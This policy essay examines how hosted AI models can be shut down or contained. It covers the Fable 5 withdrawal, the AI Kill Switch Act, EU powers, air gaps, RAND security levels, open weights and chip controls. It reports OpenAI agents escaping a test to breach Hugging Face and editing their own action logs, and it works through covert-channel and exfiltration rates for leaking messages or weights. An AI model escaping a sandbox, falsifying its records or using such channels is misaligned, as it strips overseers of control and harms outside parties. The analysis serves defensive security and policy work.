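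CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune reported that it did so late the same Friday. A provider can act this quickly because it can refuse every request to a hosted model without sending anyone to a data centre.

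Anthropic ended access to the models but kept their weights, which it would need to restore access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised, in a notice Willison quoted, to begin restoring access the next day. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Officials had targeted a group of people, but Anthropic could reliably switch off only whole models, so American customers lost models that the order allowed them to use. A provider that checked citizenship in advance could have cut off fewer people, but it would have had to collect identity documents from every user. Some users would probably have evaded the checks anyway, since the distillation campaigns used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

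The government issued the order because of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the workaround let the model find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company thought the order might have resulted from a "misunderstanding".

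The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly end public access to a hosted model under favourable conditions. In this case, one company held the weights and obeyed at once, and the published accounts contain no evidence that either model resisted.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to give the government an explicit shutdown power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to make rules requiring large providers to be able to do four things:

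- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Stopping inference goes further than ending access, because a company could cut off its customers and still run the model for its own staff. The bill does not define "shut down" and, unlike SB 1047, does not mention stopping training.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity of the risk. A provider might slow the model down, give it fewer chips or disable one of its abilities. It might also move customers who depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. If Anthropic had been able to suspend only the accounts the June order targeted, its other customers could have kept their access.

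Once the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a company to take any of the four actions. Before issuing an order, it would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

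Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake. It also leaves a file that someone could steal or restart without permission. The March draft of SB 1047 had allowed courts to order the weights deleted instead. Deletion would prevent a restart from that file, but nobody could reverse it or study what had gone wrong.

A company that broke the ordinary rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that violated the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI would lose a year's worth in 25 days:

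$500 million ÷ $20 million per day = 25 days

A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose about 15% of it over a year, a loss it might bear if it had a strong enough reason to refuse.

### Who would have to comply

The bill applies to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through an API or hosted service. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

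The duty can therefore extend to another large company that hosts the model. It would not reach a small host of an open-weight model, or someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately. The bill probably would not cover a developer that only published weights either, because a download is not a hosted service. The department would have to revise the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available, so it might narrow these gaps.

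The revenue test may also exempt new models. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill would not cover a provider for a model released this year until at least next January, because that model earned nothing last year. Under that reading, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026. The department could avoid this by counting revenue from all of a company's large models, but the bill does not clearly require that.

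### Would it cover the incidents its sponsors cited?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors cite two incidents that they say the bill addresses. One is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, for which they say the government "awkwardly" had to use an export law. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill probably doesn't cover either incident.

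The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Since the bill applies to companies that offer a system to others, an unreleased model might be exempt even without the exclusion for testing.

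An official could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and agents running commands on another company's servers had clearly left one. Some of the earlier misconduct also happened during training, which the exclusion does not mention. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of a test it had designed and was running.

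The timing may explain the poor fit. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

Some exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into concealing things or resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report every such result might test less. A narrower exclusion could end as soon as a model affected a real system outside the test, so companies could still provoke bad behaviour in a sandbox but would have to report an escape.

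Anthropic's case is even harder to fit. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

1. interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
2. unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
3. concealment by the system from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

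Amazon's researchers had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and this finding is not clearly any of these. The emergency power also applies only after an incident, while the Commerce Department acted to prevent one. Officials might have needed the export law even if the bill had been in force.

A shutdown order would probably have come too late for Hugging Face. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but the agents went from finding the credentials to downloading private code in about three days. An order could still have helped prevent a second attack.

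In late November the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in January; otherwise he would have to introduce it again. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill-switch bill in September, but no vote on it was scheduled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Europe's stop button and market powers

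The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for people who use an AI system and for the company that supplies the model. Article 14 concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

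Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to treating AI as a single local machine, because it gives one overseer a way to stop one system. If two employers screen applicants with the same hosted model, either can stop its own system, but the model keeps running for the other.

The European Commission's power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider could comply by refusing European customers and continuing to offer the same model to everyone else. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so lawyers could also dispute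 whether it covers a model that escapes from a test in Europe.

| Law or order | What has to stop | Who has to stop it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Training and the copies the developer controls | The developer | Copies that other people control |
| US export order, June 2026 | Access by foreign nationals | Anthropic | The model, for American users |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Whatever the order specifies, up to the whole system | Large providers of hosted access | Copies with small hosts or private users |
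| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk system | The person overseeing it | Other systems that use the same model |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The model's availability in the EU | The provider | The model in other markets |

All of these measures require an operator that officials can identify and compel. The provider also has to build the means of stopping a model before an emergency, as Anthropic found when it could not separate foreign users from American ones. The model doesn't have to be in one place or exist in only one copy, and the provider can stop inference without knowing all of the model's channels.

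### Who might misuse the switch

Charles (2026) objected in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The text has some protections against this. The response must be proportionate to the incident, and the department must explain each order to Congress. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

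These protections are weaker than they look. The department that issued the order also decides the first appeal, and the appeal fails if the department does not answer within five days. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders, and the bill sets no expiry date for the order. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very broad. It sets no minimum level of harm, and AI systems often do things their developers did not intend, so an official who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident that qualified.

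Supporters can reply that the government already has a shutdown power with fewer published rules, as it showed in June. Anthropic also wants a law on the subject. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts". But the bill would add a new power without repealing or limiting the export controls, so officials could still use them when the new procedure seemed too slow or too demanding.

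A working shutdown switch can also attract attackers, because someone who stole the right credentials could cut off all of a provider's customers at once. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown reduces that risk but slows the response to a real emergency. Guillotine's voting rule is one compromise, since it requires fewer administrators to tighten the isolation than to relax it.

### When people depend on the model

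Even a lawful and well-aimed order becomes harder to give as more people rely on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses. Officials who weighed only the expected costs would stop a model if:

chance of disaster × damage prevented > cost of stopping

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and an outage would cost $100 million. Stopping the model is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If hospitals and banks then build the model into their daily work, so that an outage would cost $1 billion, the chance has to be above 10%. Officials now need much stronger evidence before they act, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

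A good off switch may increase this dependence. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the bill partly because he expects companies that can shut down their agents to "deploy into higher-stakes markets". If he is right, the switch will help bring AI into the markets where shutting it down would do the most damage.

The easiest remedy is to replace the model with an older version, which the provider can run on the same chips for the same customers after a shutdown. This works unless the older version has the same fault or an intruder has taken over the servers.

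Moving customers to a competitor is harder. If two providers of equal size each use 80% of their capacity and one stops, the other has room for only a quarter of the displaced work:

20 ÷ 80 = 25%

June was an unusually easy test for Anthropic's customers, because the two models had been available for only a few days and the older ones kept running. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 so quickly. After a year, some would have had agents, staff and procedures that had never worked without it.

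SB 1047 directed developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act directs the government to do the same when it writes the rules. Neither requires a hospital or a bank to keep a backup. The provider may not know which customers run essential services, so it can't judge the damage well on its own. Customers could learn how a shutdown would affect them by practising for a day without the model.

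## Does an air gap still protect anything?

A provider ordered to shut down a model can stop only the copies it controls, so anyone who had stolen the weights could keep running the model. An air gap is an old protection against such theft. If a computer has no network connection, outsiders can't log in remotely, and a program on it can't upload files or download tools.

Other routes stay open. People carry drives in and out to install software and collect results, and technicians bring in spare parts. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers might add their own connections to get around a technical problem. They also pointed out that computers give off radio signals. An AI might adjust its computation so that someone outside could read a message in those signals. Shielding existed, but few people outside the military used it.

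Babcock and colleagues also warned that an air gap does not protect test data or the test hardware. A disconnected AI could still falsify the records its developers read. It could also alter the firmware, the built-in software of a component such as a disk, and those changes could persist into the next experiment. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted developers to be able to restore the hardware to its original state after every test.

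### How Stuxnet got in

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack across an air gap. It sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. The worm could spread on USB drives and carried its instructions, so its makers did not have to send it commands once it was inside.

Press reports differ on how Stuxnet entered Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. One from 2019 describes a mole working for Dutch intelligence, and one from 2014 describes hacked suppliers. RAND, an American research organisation, cites both in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its report on protecting models from theft. It also cites a 2021 study by the security company ESET of 17 sets of malicious software built to attack air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives, and ESET found no sign that any had used radio signals or sound.

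### A terabyte and a page of text

Covert signals have carried data off isolated computers in experiments, over short distances and with malicious software already installed. In 2014 the Israeli researcher Mordechai Guri and his colleagues sent data to a phone up to seven metres away at 13 to 60 bytes (about 100 to 480 bits) a second. Various researchers later reached 100 bits a second over several metres and 20 bits a second over about 1.5 metres.

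Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, somewhat less than Kimi K3's. That is 8 trillion bits. Over a network link of 1 gigabit a second, copying them takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

At 100 bits a second, it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 80,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 2,500 years

A message of 2,000 characters is only 16,000 bits, so it gets out in under three minutes at the same slow rate.

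| Rate | 256-bit encryption key | 2,000-character message | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | 2.2 hours |
| 480 bits a second | 0.5 seconds | 33 seconds | About 530 years |
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | About 2,500 years |
| 20 bits a second | 13 seconds | 13 minutes | About 12,700 years |

An air gap is therefore far better at keeping weights in than at stopping short messages from getting out. It would hardly keep an AI from sending instructions to an accomplice. It also protects an encryption key poorly. Companies normally encrypt their weights, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted file would need only the key to open it. At its higher security levels, RAND recommends that the key stay inside the protected hardware that uses it.

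Research ideas are another secret small enough to leak easily. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some methods that improve AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

The 2,500-year figure also depends on nobody carrying the weights out. Copying the whole terabyte to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes. RAND's recommendations include removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, and banning phones and laptops near the machines.

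### From isolating a mind to guarding a file

Early writers on boxing wanted to isolate an AI because of what it might do or say. RAND's report is about theft of the weights by criminals, employees and foreign states. It focuses on weights because they contain the results of very expensive training.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. The files are large, and most people who use a model never need to read them, so a company can give users a more limited interface. A model's design is harder to guard because it is small enough for an engineer to remember after leaving.

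RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs and the ordinary security of a cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | No more than 20 people able to copy the weights |
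| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage and a hardware limit on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence (two for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

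SL5's exception for production use is important because copies that answer customers need a connection. An air gap can therefore protect stored weights and research machines, but not the copies that most people use.

### Limits on what may leave

Because the weights are so large, a company can make them harder to steal from a connected copy by limiting how much data leaves the server. An intruder who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, so at SL3 RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can receive answers. It estimates that even at 100 tokens a second, stealing all the weights would probably take months.

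That looks cautious for an API that returns only text. If each token carries at most 17 bits, 100 tokens a second carry up to 1,700 bits a second, and sending one terabyte takes about 149 years. An API that also returns the probabilities of possible tokens would leak faster. But a limit on each account is weak against someone with many accounts. If the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found in the distillation campaigns shared the work, sending the terabyte would take a little over two days.

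SL4 instead limits everything that leaves a protected site, whichever account receives it. The limit is physical, for example a cable that can't carry more. RAND suggests that a year's output should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research. For Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, that is:

5% × 1.56 TB = 78 gigabytes a year ≈ 20,000 bits per second

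The copy in Lambda's test wrote about 298 tokens, or roughly 5,000 bits, a second. The limit would therefore allow about four such copies, whereas a large data centre may run thousands. Under RAND's definition, a provider could draw a separate boundary around each small group of servers.

Many boundaries weaken the protection, however, because every group holds the same file. Intruders who controlled 20 groups could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole file within a year. With 1,000 groups, they would need about a week. This is a worst case, since they would have to use each group's entire allowance without anyone noticing that customers were getting no answers. But a provider with many copies can't judge the risk from the limit on one copy.

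The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful protection and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly harm that work.

Anthropic has adopted a form of the idea. In May 2025 it introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, including what its paper *Activating ASL3 protections* calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These limit how quickly data can leave the places where Anthropic keeps model weights, and its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, but it gave no figures.

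Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these measures mainly guard against attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic has since named RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's weights can be no safer than the computers it rents. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The objection is hard to assess because it depends on security arrangements that the companies don't publish. It still shows why a weights file needs either one responsible operator or several equally careful ones.

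OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that the company's research systems limit outgoing connections to an allowlist. This controls where data goes, rather than how much leaves, as a bandwidth limit would. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that its rules permitted. A bandwidth limit based on the size of the weights would not have stopped them either, because the notes and passwords they posted were far smaller than the weights.

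### A draft standard for the highest level

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of how a company might reach RAND's highest security level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt this level within six months of deciding to. It began with the measures that take longest, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features.

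The draft puts an air gap around a whole network, which may cover offices and data centres in several cities. Computers in this network can read the weights only inside "weight enclaves", each of which is at a single site and runs only approved code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so stealing the weights should take impractically long even if nobody detects the theft. Enclaves have no direct network connection to each other, and staff use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the limit.

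This is an air gap only in a loose sense, because the cities still need cables between them. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link, and leaves open whether even that would keep out a powerful state. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* had already called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that understates the compromises a connected AI service requires.

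The draft is meant chiefly for a company whose models do most of their valuable work on internal AI research. A public service could not run this way. Even for internal research, the restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. One speculative solution is for the sites to exchange training updates once a day on physical drives.

The limit on output works only if the weights are much larger than everything that needs to leave the enclave. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave.

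Incoming data is another weakness, as it was at Natanz. A model needs a lot of data from outside, and an attacker could plant text in it that changes how the model behaves. The draft requires automatic checks and human review in a separate holding area, but it also states that current methods can't reliably detect text planted by a skilled attacker.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a disloyal insider that might sabotage research or copy its own weights out. The defences against spies would help here, but this draft contains no measures designed specifically for the model.

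This plan brings back much of the local picture, leaving out only the assumption that there is a single copy of the model. The company knows every site, controls the few channels, runs everything itself and builds the protection before it uses the model.

### Models on closed government networks

Some governments already use models without an internet connection. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, where it could read files but not the open internet. Google has since offered its Gemini models on equipment that customers can run offline.

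The agencies keep secret material away from outsiders, but they give up some of the convenience of a hosted model. A provider can change a hosted model or its filters for every customer at once. On a closed network, someone has to bring in, check and install each update, and known flaws remain until then. The model also can't search the web or use another company's online tools, so it can work only with the data and software the agency has brought inside.

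A provider that can't see the requests sent to its model also can't look for misuse, so it has to rely on the customer or on its own staff with security clearance to do so. Contracts can limit how the model is used. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), for example, forbids the intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. But a provider that can't observe the model can't check for itself whether the customer is complying.

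An air gap also prevents the provider from shutting down a model remotely. If the provider withdrew a model because of a dangerous fault, someone at the agency would have to receive the warning by other means and turn off the disconnected copy.

### Should dangerous tests run offline?

The incidents of 2026 are a strong reason to test agents' hacking abilities on closed networks, because the agents could not have reached outside companies from there. Most of these tests use fictional targets, so testers can load the necessary software in advance.

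Some tests do need the real internet. AISI left its test connected because a human attacker would be connected too. A closed network can't show whether an agent would find an unexpected tool online or deceive the volunteers who maintain a public software project. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a simulation. But these are reasons to open particular connections for particular tests, under live supervision, and most measurements of hacking skill don't require an internet connection.

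A complete air gap is awkward when an outside group runs the test, because the model is usually in the developer's data centre. The testers need at least a connection to the model's API, which is the one exception Anthropic now allows by default. To remove that connection, the developer would have to give the testers the weights, creating another copy to guard, or have them work at its own site, where they would be less independent.

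Babcock and colleagues' warning also still applies. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with the record of their own actions, which they could have done just as easily offline. RAND recommends sending monitoring logs through a one-way data link to a separate system where nobody can edit them. Testers could do the same, though this would protect only what the logging software had recorded correctly.

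Isolation is expensive to add later. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately. Its new controls are meant to keep one compromised program or service from opening a path to the internet by itself. In mid-August, many training runs and tests of its Astra models were still waiting to move to the new systems, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays".

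The problem also extends to training, where OpenAI's agents first looked for a way out. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. Training is harder to run offline than a short test because it uses far more tasks, many of which need outside software or data. OpenAI has promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access. It could also ask its own training teams what they need the connection for, as it does with outside testers.

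## What can be done once model weights have been copied?

Air gaps and limits on output protect weights only until a copy leaves its owner's control. That can happen in three ways: the owner publishes the weights, someone steals or leaks them, or a model copies itself to a machine its operators did not choose.

How the weights were copied affects who ends up with them. Once weights are published, thousands of people may have them within days, and most have no reason to hide them. A foreign state that steals weights gains little by sharing them, so for a while there may be only one extra copy. If a model copies itself onto a server it has broken into, the server's owner may not know the file is there.

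### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on a public message board, and people began passing them on through a file-sharing network. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but the network had no central server where Meta could have the files deleted.

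*Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that week that the leak had revived an argument over whether companies should share their AI research. Within days of the leak, programmers were running the smallest model on a laptop. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Approving each recipient gave weak protection because a single leak was enough. If a company gives a file to 1,000 people, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is:

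1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

No disaster followed the leak of the LLaMA models, but those models could do little that was dangerous, so the leak is poor evidence about what would happen if a more capable model leaked.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

A downloaded model file sends no information back to its developer. Even a developer that wanted to destroy a model would struggle to prove that it had. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training already creates many copies, on many chips and at many stages, and that the best open models take up only about a terabyte. Even if every copy were gone, other governments could not confirm it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, so he has reason to stress what they can't undo. But he is right that verified deletion is still an unsolved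 problem.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can also change them, and the developer can't see or prevent it. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the weights like everything else it learned, so further training can alter it. This takes far less computing power than the original training, because the model keeps the abilities it already has.

A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability instead of teaching the model to refuse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI measured how well the model could write working attacks on software, and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Someone who wanted to restore the ability would have to retrain the model, which should be harder than removing a refusal. But attacking software draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer can't completely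 remove the ability from a model it sells to programmers.

### Three months behind

The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models with 368.

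Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights. Such a gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes the weights of a better model. Epoch AI's own index gives a longer average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these comparisons can include.

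A company that keeps a dangerous ability behind an API can therefore expect a few months before a similar ability is available in downloadable weights that nobody can withdraw. Project Glasswing's members had a nine-week head start before Anthropic released a comparable model to the public. They would have had somewhat longer if Anthropic had waited for open-weight models to catch up, but probably not years.

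### The case for publishing

Open weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission, and some safety research depends on this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could copy themselves to other machines. The researchers could run the full test only on open-weight models, because Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights. They had Claude and GPT models copy an open-weight model instead.

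Open-weight models are also more resilient. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. Such an order would not have affected a hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers. Hugging Face's security team could work during the July intrusion because it had a model whose provider could not block its requests. For the same reason, no one can shut down a copy that a criminal is running.

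The third argument is about power. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, but many more of open-weight ones, and finds that open models cut costs greatly once they can do a task. Providers have a harder time exploiting customers who can switch. But Interconnects also finds that use of open models is highly concentrated, and few people own the eight-chip server needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Publishing a model that large moves some power from its developer to the companies that can afford to host it, which is still better than having a single provider.

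These benefits are substantial, and developers lose few of them by waiting. A company can still publish a model after holding it back for six months, but it can't reverse its decision once it has published.

### Controlling the chips

A weights file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips with enough memory, so several of the remaining controls apply to hardware. These controls work much better against training than against use. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a control made chips twice as hard to get, it would seriously hinder a company training a rival model, but a group that needed eight chips to run a copied model would probably find them.

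The United States already limits exports of advanced chips, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the limits to renting them. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in other countries. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

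This rule depends on who owns the customer, not on which model the customer runs, so it would not stop an American criminal from running a stolen model. It also has less effect where people can use other chips, such as the Huawei processors that support K3.1 Pro.

Cloud providers can check who is renting their machines. To comply with the November rule, a data centre now has to find out where its larger customers' parent companies are based. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes much broader checks, so that an AI acting alone could not rent computing power, open financial accounts or find paid work online. Some of these services would have to confirm that the customer was human.

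Such checks would apply to anyone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines. But a provider would notice a stranger who rented 10,000 chips much more easily than one who rented eight. False identities also weaken these checks, as the distillation campaigns showed, and an intruder who takes over someone else's server doesn't need an account.

**Location checks** would help officials find smuggled chips. One method sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away:

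10 milliseconds × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A slow reply proves less about a chip's location than a fast one, because the network may have caused the delay. Even knowing the chip's exact location would not show which model it is running.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported American chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), possible methods include inspections, statements by companies and timed signals. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

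In mid-November lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, found two weaknesses in the March version. The government would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Inspections would be "periodic", which could give owners time to move smuggled chips before inspectors arrived.

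NVIDIA has since acted without waiting for the law. At the end of November, it announced that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify its chips' locations, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company is also expanding its own limits on foreign sales.

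**A remotely controlled licence** would let someone stop a chip as well as find it. The chip would work only while it held a digital permit, and would shut down if the issuer refused to renew it. Barnett proposes a similar chip that has to prove its location to function, with a mechanism that is permanently on and hard to tamper with. Governments would have to require such a mechanism in new chips, and the chips people already own would keep running without it. Like a provider's shutdown switch, it would attract attackers, who might use stolen keys to disable data centres around the world.

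### Spreading the work over many small sites

All these hardware controls are weaker if people can combine many small machines. Developers normally train a large model in one place because its chips have to exchange updates constantly. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 5.6 terabytes. Over an internet connection of 1 gigabit a second, that takes more than 12 hours:

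5,600,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 44,800 seconds ≈ 12.4 hours

Newer methods let each site train on its own for longer and then send a compressed update. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines across three continents. In early 2026, another group trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, over the ordinary internet. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 39 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B, so training spread across the internet is still far from producing the largest models. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this kind of training.

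Training also becomes cheaper every year. The estimates Barnett cites for how fast the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls range from 3 times to 60 times a year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, then after two years a similar one would need:

at 3 times a year: 100,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 11,000 chips

at 60 times a year: 100,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 28 chips

If a copied model needed 11,000 chips to run, officials could watch for anyone assembling that many, but 28 chips would fit in four servers and be harder to notice. This approach therefore depends heavily on how many chips the model needs, which researchers know only very roughly.

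Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored group of chips may have. A limit of one terabyte would keep K3.1 Pro off unmonitored machines unless someone compressed it, but a model with 27 billion parameters would still fit. He also suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, though a skilled group might disguise them.

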